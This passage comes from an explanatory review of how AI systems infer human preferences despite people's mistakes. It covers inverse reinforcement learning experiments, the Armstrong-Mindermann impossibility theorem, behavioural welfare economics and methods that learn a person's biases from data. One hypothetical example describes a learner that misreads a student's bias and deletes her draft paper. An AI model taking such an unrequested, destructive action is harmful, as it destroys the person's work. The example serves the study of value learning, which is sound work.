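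In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop she passes on the way. Another branch of the donut shop was closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense if she wanted a donut all along. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. Beth avoids the donut shop by taking a longer route to the cafe, as a sophisticated planner would. She also passes a closed noodle shop. She may have wanted noodles and settled for the cafe if she thought the shop was open, but if she knew it was closed, her walk is no evidence of how much she likes noodles.

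Evans and colleagues checked the model's inferences against those of human judges in three experiments:

- In the first, 120 people knew that the walker was familiar with the town and had seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to the explanation that Alice had given in to temptation and Beth had avoided it.
- In the second, people had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. The model and the people agreed on the three leading explanations for each route. False beliefs and simple preferences came out ahead of temptation, which explains the routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.
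- In the third, 50 people saw a walker choose the donut shop twice and the cafe once, by Beth's detour. Of these, 54% judged that the walker preferred the cafe, and the model gave that conclusion a probability of 0.59. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as noise.

The second experiment supports the approach better than the third, whose 54% result had a margin of error of 7 points and so is compatible with an even split. All three experiments compare the model with human opinion about invented walkers, who have no true preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues listed finding another standard of comparison among their priorities for further work.

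Inferring beliefs and wishes together can mislead when either could explain the same behavior. A learner could choose between the two accounts of the commuter, for example, only by relying on its prior. Evans and colleagues gave every belief and utility within set bounds the same prior probability, and in such a case that choice would determine what the learner concludes.

### Limited planning and slips of goal or action

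A person may also go wrong because she doesn't look far enough ahead. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person on a grid who looks at most four steps ahead. She walks to a reward at the bottom because the one at the top is too far away for her to consider. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, combined limited planning with two kinds of slip. Their simulated person goes through the following procedure at every step:

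1. With a small probability, she confuses her goal with a similar one, or corrects an earlier confusion. Someone who means to spell "pear" with lettered blocks might aim for "paer" for a while.
2. She follows her existing plan unless it has run out or no longer fits the situation. In that case she plans again with a random limit on how much she thinks. Her search follows a rule of thumb, with some noise, and stops at the limit even if she has not found a way to the goal.
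3. She carries out the planned action, except that with a small probability she does something else at random.

This procedure can produce serious errors that the Boltzmann formula makes very unlikely. Under that formula, a person knows the long-run value of every situation and errs only when acting on that knowledge. That is hard to believe even for a children's puzzle, since eight lettered blocks have about 400,000 possible arrangements, as Alanqary and colleagues observed in a workshop version of their work.

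They tested how well the procedure matched people's interpretations of mistakes. Participants watched animated characters and said at intervals which goal they thought each was pursuing. In the first experiment, each character moved through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. Eighteen participants each watched 16 sequences. In one, a character used its key on the first door to the red gem and then got stuck at a second. As soon as the first door opened, the participants recognised that the character wanted the red gem. The Boltzmann model shifted probability to the yellow gem, the only one the character could still reach without a key.

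In the second experiment, 27 participants watched characters stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When a character built "paer", people understood it as an attempt at "pear", but the Boltzmann model gave a higher probability to "reap", because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full procedure's probabilities had a correlation with participants' judgements of 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, where 1 is a perfect match in how they rise and fall. These were the best overall results in each experiment.

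The Boltzmann model did slightly better than the full procedure when the characters in the maze took only a few false steps. In the block experiment, other models also slightly outperformed the full procedure on errors of planning and of action. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that these planning errors looked like random slips because they took only one or two moves to undo.

The researchers designed the sequences to contain the mistakes their procedure describes, and they fitted its settings to the same judgements they used to score it. The fit held up across most of the settings they tried, which makes overfitting less likely. The experiments are good evidence that observers distinguish several kinds of mistake, but they don't measure how often real people make each kind. The procedure also needs the right rule of thumb. In the maze, the characters judged distance as if the doors were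 not there. A learner that assumed everyone did this would misread someone who always checks for locked doors.

### Finding the model that fits

Each model requires different knowledge about the person, and different observations would count against it.

| Mistake model | What the learner needs to know about the person | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Which options she considers and how reliably she picks the better one | She repeats the same error, or errs as often when more is at stake |
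| LESS | Which options seem alike to her | Adding a near-duplicate draws many people away from a quite different option |
| Habits, as in the policy version | How strongly she sticks to what she has done before | Her earlier choices don't help to predict later ones |
| Hyperbolic discounting | How steeply she discounts, and whether she foresees changing her mind | She makes the same choice a month ahead and on the day |
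| False beliefs | What she has seen, heard or been told | She makes the same choice after she learns the facts |
| Limited planning | How far she looks ahead and by what rule of thumb | She errs just as often when the consequences are one step away |
| Slips of goal or action | Which goals and actions are easy to confuse | She carries on with the error after she has had time to notice it |

Watching a person repeatedly in the same situation rarely distinguishes between two of these models, so a learner needs to watch her in situations where the models predict different behavior. One way to test for random slips is to change the stakes, because such slips should become rarer as the stakes rise. If she knows the stakes have changed and her error rate stays the same, something other than random slips is contributing to her errors.

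The learner could tell Alice that the nearer donut shop is open and see where she goes next time. If she wanted a donut and hadn't known about the shop, she will now go there. If she still sets out for the cafe and ends up in the shop on the way, temptation becomes a more likely explanation. Someone could tell a naive person from a sophisticated one by offering her a way to bind herself, such as a deposit that she loses if she skips the gym. A sophisticated person may accept, while a naive one sees no need.

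How long an error lasts helps to distinguish a slip from a bad plan. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves home without her keys. If she turns back after one step, she probably took a step too many. If she gets as far as the bus stop, she more likely failed to plan.

A learner can give several mistake models some prior probability, as Evans and colleagues did with their types of planner, and update the weights as it observes behaviour. This protects it from relying on a single wrong assumption, but the more kinds of error it allows, the more combinations of wishes and errors will fit the same behaviour. It therefore makes sense to include only the errors that are plausible in the setting. A taxi driver on familiar roads may show little more than random slips and habits, while someone choosing a pension may well be misinformed and impatient too. *Beyond Preferences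 in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that models should also represent the reasons people act on, including the evaluative concepts they use when they decide.

After the learner has identified the right process, it still has to choose what counts as a mistake. The gym-goer wants to exercise before she buys the membership, but once inside she wants to go home. Skalse and Abate point out that under hyperbolic discounting there is no single clear sense in which one policy is better than another. Evans and colleagues took a person's preferences to be her utilities before any discounting, which makes going home the mistake. Someone else might say the mistake was buying the membership, because she knows best how unpleasant exercise is when she is inside the gym.

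## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Watching the gym-goer for longer would not settle whether her mistake was buying the membership or going home. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that this problem is general. Even knowing a person's complete policy, as in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, would not rule out any reward function.

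### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives every action in every state a score between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the person's policy π, and a pair is *compatible* with π if p(R) = π. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π and how the environment works perfectly.

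**Theorem.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

**Proof.** Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

Behaviour excludes very few planners either, because any planner that could produce π under some reward function remains possible. In Bayes' rule, the probability of the behaviour given the reward function becomes

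P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. The term P(p) is the probability the learner gives to each planner before it observes anything, and without it the left-hand side has no value. A mistake model supplies this term. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

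### Three degenerate explanations

Consider a man who drives to work over the bridge every day, whatever the traffic. A sensible explanation might be that he enjoys the view, or that he has never checked the other road. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other explanations, which they call degenerate:

| Planner | Reward function | Why he takes the bridge | What a learner that optimised this reward would do |
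|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: takes the bridge whatever the reward function is | 0 for everything | The planner ignores reward | Anything, since every outcome scores the same |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the bridge, 0 for any other road | The bridge has the highest score | Keep him on the bridge |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the bridge, 0 for any other road | The bridge has the lowest score | Keep him off the bridge |

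The same construction works for everything else he does if we replace "the bridge" with whatever he would do in that situation. All three pairs therefore predict his behaviour perfectly. Under the greedy pair, everything he does is exactly what he wants, so a learner that accepted it would imitate him. The anti-greedy pair implies that he has made the worst available choice at every moment of his life, which nobody would believe, although nothing in his behaviour contradicts it.

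### How much a learner could lose

The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is the value lost by following π instead of the best policy for R:

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

Here V\*(R) is the highest achievable value and V(π, R) is the value of π. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a bound on regret in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to a learner that sees only a flawed person's behaviour. For any policy π the learner might follow,

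max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

So whatever policy π the learner chooses, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest possible regret, M. Some reward function R′ allows a regret of M. The value of π under the negative of this function, −R′, is minus its value under R′, so the two values cancel when we add π's regrets under R′ and −R′. The sum is the difference between the best and worst achievable values under R′, which is M. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be M/2 or more.

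If a learner chooses between two roads for a single trip, and each road is worth between −1 and 1, its regret can be at most 2. Always picking the bridge could lead to a regret of 2, while tossing a coin leads to an average regret of 1 at worst, half the maximum.

The bound assumes that the learner cannot exclude any reward function, and it describes the worst case, however unlikely. It would not apply to a learner that had grounds to rule out the reversed reward functions. Machine learning has many similar results, called "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method does well on every conceivable problem. The usual way around them is to prefer simpler explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor.

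### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes very little extra code. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
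2. Anyone who has the policy can write down each degenerate pair with very little extra code. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest compatible pairs.
3. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then applies p. Since the two reversals cancel, −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. A sensible pair thus has a reversed twin of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the opposite.
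4. A sensible pair is probably much more complex than the policy, because it also has to specify how far each bias distorts each decision.

They proved the first three steps for programming languages that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which they supported with evidence about human judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include the size of this effect for each product and person. It would also have to settle questions on which people disagree. In another study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People's assessments of their own values can also change with the order of the questions.

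A simplicity prior may make the reversed twin less of a threat. Under the usual version, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so a twin ten bits longer would be about a thousand times less probable. A learner that optimised the probability-weighted average of R and −R would then still pursue R, because the average is a positive multiple of R whenever R is more probable than −R. However, the twin might equally be the shorter one, and more data could not correct this. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories make the same predictions, their relative probability never changes. This does no harm in physics, where either theory will do for making predictions, but the two theories of a person's preferences recommend opposite actions.

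Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. A learner could penalise slow programs as well as long ones, but the indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy. Penalising only complex reward functions favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and penalising only complex planners favours the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a person who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

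### Why more environments or a look inside do not help

Researchers in IRL already knew that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh divided this ambiguity into two kinds. The first does no harm, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged. The second arises because the learner has seen too few situations. If a driver takes a scenic road that is also the fastest, one trip doesn't show which quality he likes, but his choice on a day when roadworks slow it down might. An observer who sees optimal behaviour across a rich enough set of environments can remove this second kind of ambiguity.

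That method works because the observer knows the driver is optimal. If the driver might not be, his choice during the roadworks has as many explanations as his choice on any other day. Testing him in a thousand cities wouldn't solve this, because it would only reveal more of his policy, and the theorem already assumes the observer knows all of it.

Looking inside the person's head might help, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a poker hand. A player has a strong hand that loses only if her opponent, Bob, holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and be judging by the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that she will lose. Her call fits both explanations, though their reward functions are exact opposites. If she were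 a computer program, an observer could check whether her code estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if a variable called "probability of winning" actually represented that probability. With a human player, the observer would have to establish what her brain states represent, which takes further assumptions.

### Does the theorem prove too much?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language used. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the one-character description "0" and every other pair has a very long one, and that their result would fail in that language. They therefore restrict it to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list take little code. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But anyone designing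 a language to make the sensible pair short would already have to know which pair was sensible, so this way of avoiding the result relies on the missing premise.

AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that Occam's razor might be enough after all. He noted that physicists also explain observations with a pair, the laws of nature and the initial conditions of the universe. This pair has degenerate versions too, such as an empty initial state with a law that lists everything that will happen. Most people still trust Occam's razor in physics, so he suspected that the argument against it proved too much.

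Kokotajlo also attacked the fourth step. Armstrong and Mindermann had argued that the sensible pair was complex, but he objected that they had not shown it to be more complex than the shortest program that generates the person's policy. Human behaviour is complex too, and that program might work by applying the person's real planner to their real reward function. In that case every degenerate pair would contain the program plus a little more, because degenerate pairs are built from the policy, and the sensible pair would be the simplest.

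Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict events, including what would happen under other conditions. He said the equivalent task here is to predict the policy, and that dividing it into a planner and a reward function is an extra step. He also argued that the sensible pair generates a detailed account of the person's biases as well as the policy, so it must be longer than the policy alone unless some simple procedure can calculate the biases from the policy. Nobody has found such a procedure. Kokotajlo answered that Armstrong was assuming the point in dispute.

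Kokotajlo's objection doesn't affect the theorem, but it shows how much depends on the conjecture. He thought the argument against Occam's razor was weak, though he didn't believe that the razor was sufficient. He expected the simplest account of human behaviour to have many components, with no obvious line between planner and reward function. People would then have to debate which components an AI system should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

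Simplicity can still help us choose between explanations that people already find sensible. Kokotajlo's example is a man who claims to care about the poor but donates little, and donates conspicuously. The hypothesis that he wants to look generous needs fewer special excuses than the hypothesis that he wants to help.

### Where the missing premise could come from

People constantly infer each other's wishes and errors, and their inferences often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. These assumptions, which the researchers call *normative*, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The researchers hoped that a few normative assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from data, and later experiments have added such assumptions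 to learning algorithms.

People's judgements of each other's mistakes can supply some of the information that behaviour lacks. Almost everyone would reject the anti-greedy account of the man on the bridge, so even crude judgements rule out the worst explanations. They are less useful for subtler errors, because cultures and individuals disagree about these and people are partly blind to their own biases.

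A learner could instead rely on what people say after reflection. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave people incentives to report which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices conflicted with the axioms they had endorsed, the researchers let them reconsider. Many participants wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit. This is good evidence that they regarded some of their choices as mistakes, but a learner that trusts the revised choices more than the originals is making a normative assumption.

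The economists Kőszegi and Rabin argue in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) that every conclusion about welfare needs premises that choices cannot test, even if people never make mistakes. Someone who always shares when she can might enjoy sharing, or she might share only to avoid guilt and be happier if she never had the opportunity. Her choices would be the same in both cases. Because economists have to assume something, they can start with assumptions that are easy to accept, and Kőszegi and Rabin build their method on tasks whose goals hardly anyone would dispute.

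*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) sets out the method in three steps. The economist first finds a situation in which a person's preferences are obvious, so that her bets reveal what she believes. The next step is to compare these beliefs with the true probabilities. If they differ, the economist looks for a general theory of the mistake and uses it to interpret the person's other choices.

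Their main example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after several heads in a row, tails is "due". Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times, and a person chooses between two bets on the next flip:

| | If heads | If tails | Average payoff with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet she chooses | $85 | $120 | $102.50 |
| Bet she rejects | $120 | $90 | $105.00 |

If she wants the higher average payoff, she must believe the chance of tails is above 54%. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake. Suppose that, after three heads, she would rather have four apples on heads and four oranges on tails than five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She gives up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, which she thinks more likely, so she prefers oranges. A learner that ignored her mistake couldn't have concluded this.

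The method assumes that how much she values money doesn't depend on how a coin lands. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that someone could instead suppose that she likes betting on tails after heads, which would explain the same bets. They reject this as implausible and note that it would predict little about her behaviour elsewhere. An economist could similarly invite the commuter to bet on which road is faster. If she bet on the bridge, this would reveal her false belief, but it wouldn't rule out that she also likes the view.

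### Whether there is a rational self to recover

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, questioned whether this always has an answer. They accept that it does in some cases, such as when households buy the same electricity on a needlessly expensive tariff. Other cases lack an objective standard like price. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, whereas students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which figure is wrong.

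In their view, purification assumes that everyone has an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. To test this assumption, they imagine a cafeteria customer, Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit according to which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but unlimited knowledge, attention, intelligence and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these considerations do not settle which is better, he can follow his inclination towards the more prominent one without making any error of reasoning. Joe's choice would then not be a mistake, and there would be no hidden ranking to recover.

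Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer cannot identify the right reward function from behaviour. Infante and colleagues go further and doubt that every person has one.

*Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2007) takes an approach that requires less. It separates the options from the "ancillary conditions" of a choice, such as how a cafeteria displays its food, which the person assessing welfare regards as irrelevant. If someone chooses fruit over cake under all such conditions, the method ranks fruit as better for her. If her choice varies, the method leaves the two unranked. Bernheim explains that this defines welfare directly in terms of choice, without reference to underlying objectives.

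Because this leaves many options unranked, Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices made when something impaired the person's attention, her use of information or her ability to carry out her plans. This brings back a normative assumption, since someone has to decide what counts as an impairment. In the gym-goer's case, the method does not rank exercising against going home if the time of choosing is an ancillary condition. It ranks exercising higher only if someone first decides that temptation impaired her choice inside the gym.

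Philosophers have since defended both approaches. Thoma (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework can withstand the criticism if economists rethink why they measure welfare by choices. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing the process of reasoning from the coherence of a person's attitudes. On this view, purified preferences can be a coherent version of what the person already prefers, and no inner agent has to reason its way to them. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden still holds that most of the field relies on an inner agent with no basis in psychology.

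The coherence view avoids the strange psychology, but it doesn't determine what Joe should eat. Always preferring cake and always preferring fruit are equally coherent, and if the cafeteria displayed each prominently half the time, each would imply that about half of his choices were mistakes. A learner acting for him could leave cake and fruit unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel would, or ask him. If it always served one, it would be relying on a preference his behaviour doesn't reveal.

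## Learning the mistake model from data

Kőszegi and Rabin use a theory of a person's mistakes to interpret her choices. A machine-learning system can try something similar with thousands of examples and without such a theory. Because of the impossibility theorem, it still needs some assumption besides the behaviour, but this can be much less specific than a formula for each bias.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two such premises. They wanted to avoid assuming particular biases in advance because a wrong guess can do harm. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that attributed her behaviour to impatience might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft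 so that she could write it again.

### Training a network to plan as the person does

Shah and colleagues represented the planner with a neural network that takes a map and the reward for each square, and returns the probability of each move from each square. The network's structure is based on value iteration, a standard procedure that calculates a square's long-run value from the values of its neighbours.

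If a program knows the rewards, it can adjust this network's weights until the network reproduces what the person did. If it already has a trained network, it can keep the weights fixed and adjust the rewards to fit the person's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, so they used one network for all maps. That assumption doesn't exclude the reversed twin, who wants the opposite, so they tried two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm.

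The *known-rewards* method assumes that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks:

1. Train the network on those tasks until it reproduces the person's behaviour, mistakes included.
2. Freeze the network.
3. In each remaining task, adjust the rewards until the frozen network reproduces what the person did there.

The *near-optimal* method has no known rewards and assumes that the person plans fairly well:

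1. Generate random maps and rewards, and calculate the optimal behaviour for each.
2. Train the network to reproduce this optimal behaviour.
3. Freeze the network and use it to make a first estimate of the person's rewards from her actual behaviour.
4. Adjust the network and the rewards together until they fit her behaviour better.

In the last step, the network can learn the person's biases. Because it starts out planning well, it is unlikely to end at the reversed solution, in which the reward has the opposite sign and the person is modeled as trying to minimize it.

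### What the learned planners achieved

The demonstrators were simulated agents that moved around 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried a positive or negative reward and moves sometimes slipped sideways. One demonstrator planned optimally, and two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. Of the other three, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose its moves by the Boltzmann formula, making twelve in all.

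Each method received 8,000 examples of behaviour. The known-rewards method also received the rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000, while the near-optimal method had to infer the rewards for all 8,000. Shah and colleagues then ran a perfect planner on the inferred rewards and measured how much of the highest possible true reward it collected.

For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational person and used it to infer rewards. They also tried an exact planning program that assumed optimal behaviour. The table averages the results within each group of demonstrators. Its last column gives the share of moves each method predicted correctly after the walls had moved, over all twelve demonstrators.

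| Method | Reward collected, six demonstrators without noise | Reward collected, six with noise | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 59% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 59% |
| Known-rewards method | 87% | 92% | 60% |
| Near-optimal method | 87% | 86% | 61% |
| Network and rewards fitted together, without the near-optimal start | 3% | 3% | 69% |
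| Exact planner that assumes optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% | 24% |

For all twelve demonstrators, the method with no further assumption predicted moves better than any other, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. The exact planner predicted moves worst but inferred the most useful rewards when there was no noise. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers all the prediction scores, but the results still support Christiano's argument about prediction.

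Over all twelve demonstrators, the known-rewards method collected 90% of the possible reward and the near-optimal method 86%. The network that assumed Boltzmann rationality collected 80%, and the one that assumed optimality collected 67%. So learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But using a network instead of an exact planner reduced the reward. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner reached 98%, while the two learned planners stayed below 90%. The network made only ten rounds of updates, probably too few to plan exactly on maps of this size. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the biases.

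That conclusion fits the demonstrators without noise better than the noisy ones. With noise, the exact planner's average fell to 48%, and for two demonstrators it collected only 9%. An exact planner that assumed Boltzmann rationality would have been a fairer comparison for the noisy demonstrators, but the results do not include one. Shah told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview about the work that dropping the network would have improved the Boltzmann results too.

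The maps were also an easy test of a learner's ability to correct for bias. A biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows the learner where it is, and a perfect planner can then go there and stay. This may be why learning the biases brought no gain over assuming optimality when there was no noise. The clearest gain came with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the known-rewards method collected about 99% and the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality collected about 76%.

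### Going straight from behaviour to reward

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, also use tasks with known rewards, but they don't model the planner. For each training task they have recordings of behaviour and a sample of states labelled with their rewards. One network summarises the recordings, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of a given state. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and true rewards. Given recordings from a new task, the system produces a reward function, and ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy for it.

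The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average reward over all the training cases with the same behaviour. Suppose the training data contain many commuters who take the bridge on 80% of mornings. According to their labels, 30% of them like the bridge, while 70% want the faster road and are wrong about which it is. With the utilities used earlier, the average is 0.416 for the bridge and 0.970 for the ring road. The system would therefore send the next such commuter by the ring road, using information from the labels that her behaviour alone could not provide.

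Schwarzer and colleagues proved that the inferred reward function converges to this average as the number of training tasks grows. A policy that is optimal for the average also has the highest expected value given the behaviour, by an extension of Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, the network is flexible enough to represent the average, training finds the best possible fit, the labelled states cover every part of the environment the system might visit, and new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour. Even when these conditions hold, the system can't learn much from uninformative behaviour. If commuters took the same road whatever they wanted, the system would learn only what commuters want on average.

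The main experiments used a simulated robot arm. In the *reach* task it had to move its gripper to a goal, and in *pick-and-place* it had to carry an object there. Some demonstrations were deliberately misleading, with the gripper circling a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. Others were gestures, in which the gripper reached towards the goal without touching the object. A score of 1 means being at the goal throughout, 0 means being no closer than at the start, and a negative score means being further away.

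| Task and demonstrations | Policy trained on the inferred reward | Policy trained on the true reward | Three imitation methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, circling the opposite point | 0.93 | 0.96 | −1.81 to −0.93 |
| Pick-and-place, circling the opposite point | 0.78 | 0.90 | About 0 |
| Pick-and-place, gestures only | 0.82 | 0.90 | About 0 |

The imitation methods assume the demonstrations are correct, and they had no labelled tasks to learn from. Comparing their scores with the system's therefore shows how much the labels helped, not how the system compares with another method that has the same information.

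The method needed many labels. These results used 10,000 labelled states for each of 1,280 tasks, or 12.8 million labels in total. With 80 tasks and 100 labels for each, the score on misleading demonstrations fell to 0.50 for reach and 0.02 for pick-and-place. The inferred reward function sometimes had false peaks where the labels missed part of the space, and reinforcement learning led the arm to them.

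Schwarzer and colleagues also trained a network to predict the best action instead of the reward. It scored 0.70 on pick-and-place with the same small data set. But this method requires labelers who know the best action in each state, and the system cannot perform the task better than the actions they label as best.

They also reran the gridworld tests of Shah and colleagues, using a network that predicted a map of rewards directly from the demonstrator's policy. After training on 5,000 labelled examples, it came close to the maximum for all twelve demonstrators and matched or beat the known-rewards method on each. They suggest it does better because it doesn't have to learn a planner and then work backwards through it. If so, the loss Shah and colleagues found came from their network planner and is avoidable when labelled tasks are available. The result doesn't help a learner that has no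 labels and must rely on near-optimal planning.

In both studies, the labels came from simulators that calculate the reward of any state, and the demonstrators were programs. Schwarzer and colleagues consider it an open problem to estimate labels from sources such as people's preferences or facial expressions. They list earlier studies in which real people performed tasks with known rewards. Researchers used the people's behavior to estimate their rationality parameters or their false beliefs about how the environment responds. In one case, they judged a driver's skill from the knowledge that hitting obstacles is bad.

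Labels are harder to justify for goals that nobody has managed to write down, because someone would have to decide what each person in the training data really wanted. Shah told Filan that knowing the rewards was "unrealistic in practice". If the labelers assume that every commuter wants the faster road, the system will learn to treat taking the slower road for the view as a mistake.

### People who are still learning what they like

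These methods assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same while the learner watches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what an observer can infer about someone who is still finding out what she likes. In their example, a viewer samples film genres and experiences the reward of each choice, but the observer sees only what she chose. Their results are theorems, and they ran no experiments.

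One way to describe such a person is by her regret, added up over T choices. If R\*(a) is the true reward of action a and a\* is the best action, this total is

Reg(T) = Σ (R\*(a\*) − R\*(a_t))

where the sum runs over her choices a_1 to a_T. She is a *no-regret* learner if this total grows more slowly than T, so that her average loss per choice falls towards zero. The definition says nothing about how she learns.

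An observer can do almost as well as the viewer by guessing that whatever she chose last time is best. His guesses repeat her choices one step late, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, his total loss exceeds hers by at most 1, the most he can lose on his first guess. If the viewer's total regret is at most the square root of the number of films, then after 10,000 films she has lost at most 100 and the observer at most 101, so his average loss per guess is at most about 0.01. When her situation changes from one choice to the next, he can repeat what she last did in the same situation, which adds at most 1 to his total loss for each distinct situation.

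The observer cannot count on learning more than this. Suppose a viewer watches a thriller every night, from the first night on. She has no regret whether she enjoys only thrillers or enjoys every genre equally. Any estimate of her reward function must therefore be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of these cases, however many nights the observer watches. If thrillers disappeared from the catalogue, he would not know what to recommend.

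The alternative model assumes that she estimates each option's reward and chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimates and a fixed β. It also assumes that her estimates improve fast enough for their total error to grow more slowly than T. Because β stays fixed, she still chooses worse options now and then, and the learner can infer how much worse they are from how often she chooses them.

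The observer can then estimate her rewards from p(a), the share of her past choices that went to option a:

R(a) = (1/β) × (log p(a) − average of log p over all options) + constant

If β is 1 and she has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries, the estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96, apart from the constant. These will be somewhat wrong because 100 films are a small sample and some of her early choices reflected mistaken beliefs about her tastes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that both errors shrink. If the total error of her own estimates grows like √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, like √(T log T), so his average error falls towards zero.

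The observer has to know β, or he will get the size of the differences wrong. The formula also gives no finite estimate until she has tried every option, and the theorem covers only errors made after that. With a large film catalogue, that point may never come. Options she seldom picks make the bound much weaker.

| What the observer wants to recover | No-regret learner | Learner who converges to Boltzmann choice |
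|---|---|---|
| The best action | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| How likely a Boltzmann-rational person with her true rewards would be to choose each action | Proved impossible | Conjectured |
| The full reward function | Proved impossible | Proved possible, up to a constant, if β is known |

The table applies both to a single repeated choice and to situations that change. It lists recovering the best action as a conjecture even in a case where the observer can recover the full reward function. For a single repeated choice, acting on an estimated reward function loses at most twice the estimate's largest error, so the proved result already limits this loss once she has tried everything. Only the faster rate that Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture is still unproved there.

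Neither model covers someone who has stopped learning. The commuter who is wrong about the ring road keeps losing 1.109 a morning as long as she doesn't time her trips. An observer who assumed her beliefs were converging to the truth would conclude that she likes the bridge.

### Checking the assumptions with real people

Each method relies on a different claim about people, and an experiment could count against each claim.

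| Method | What it has to assume | How to check it with people |
|---|---|---|
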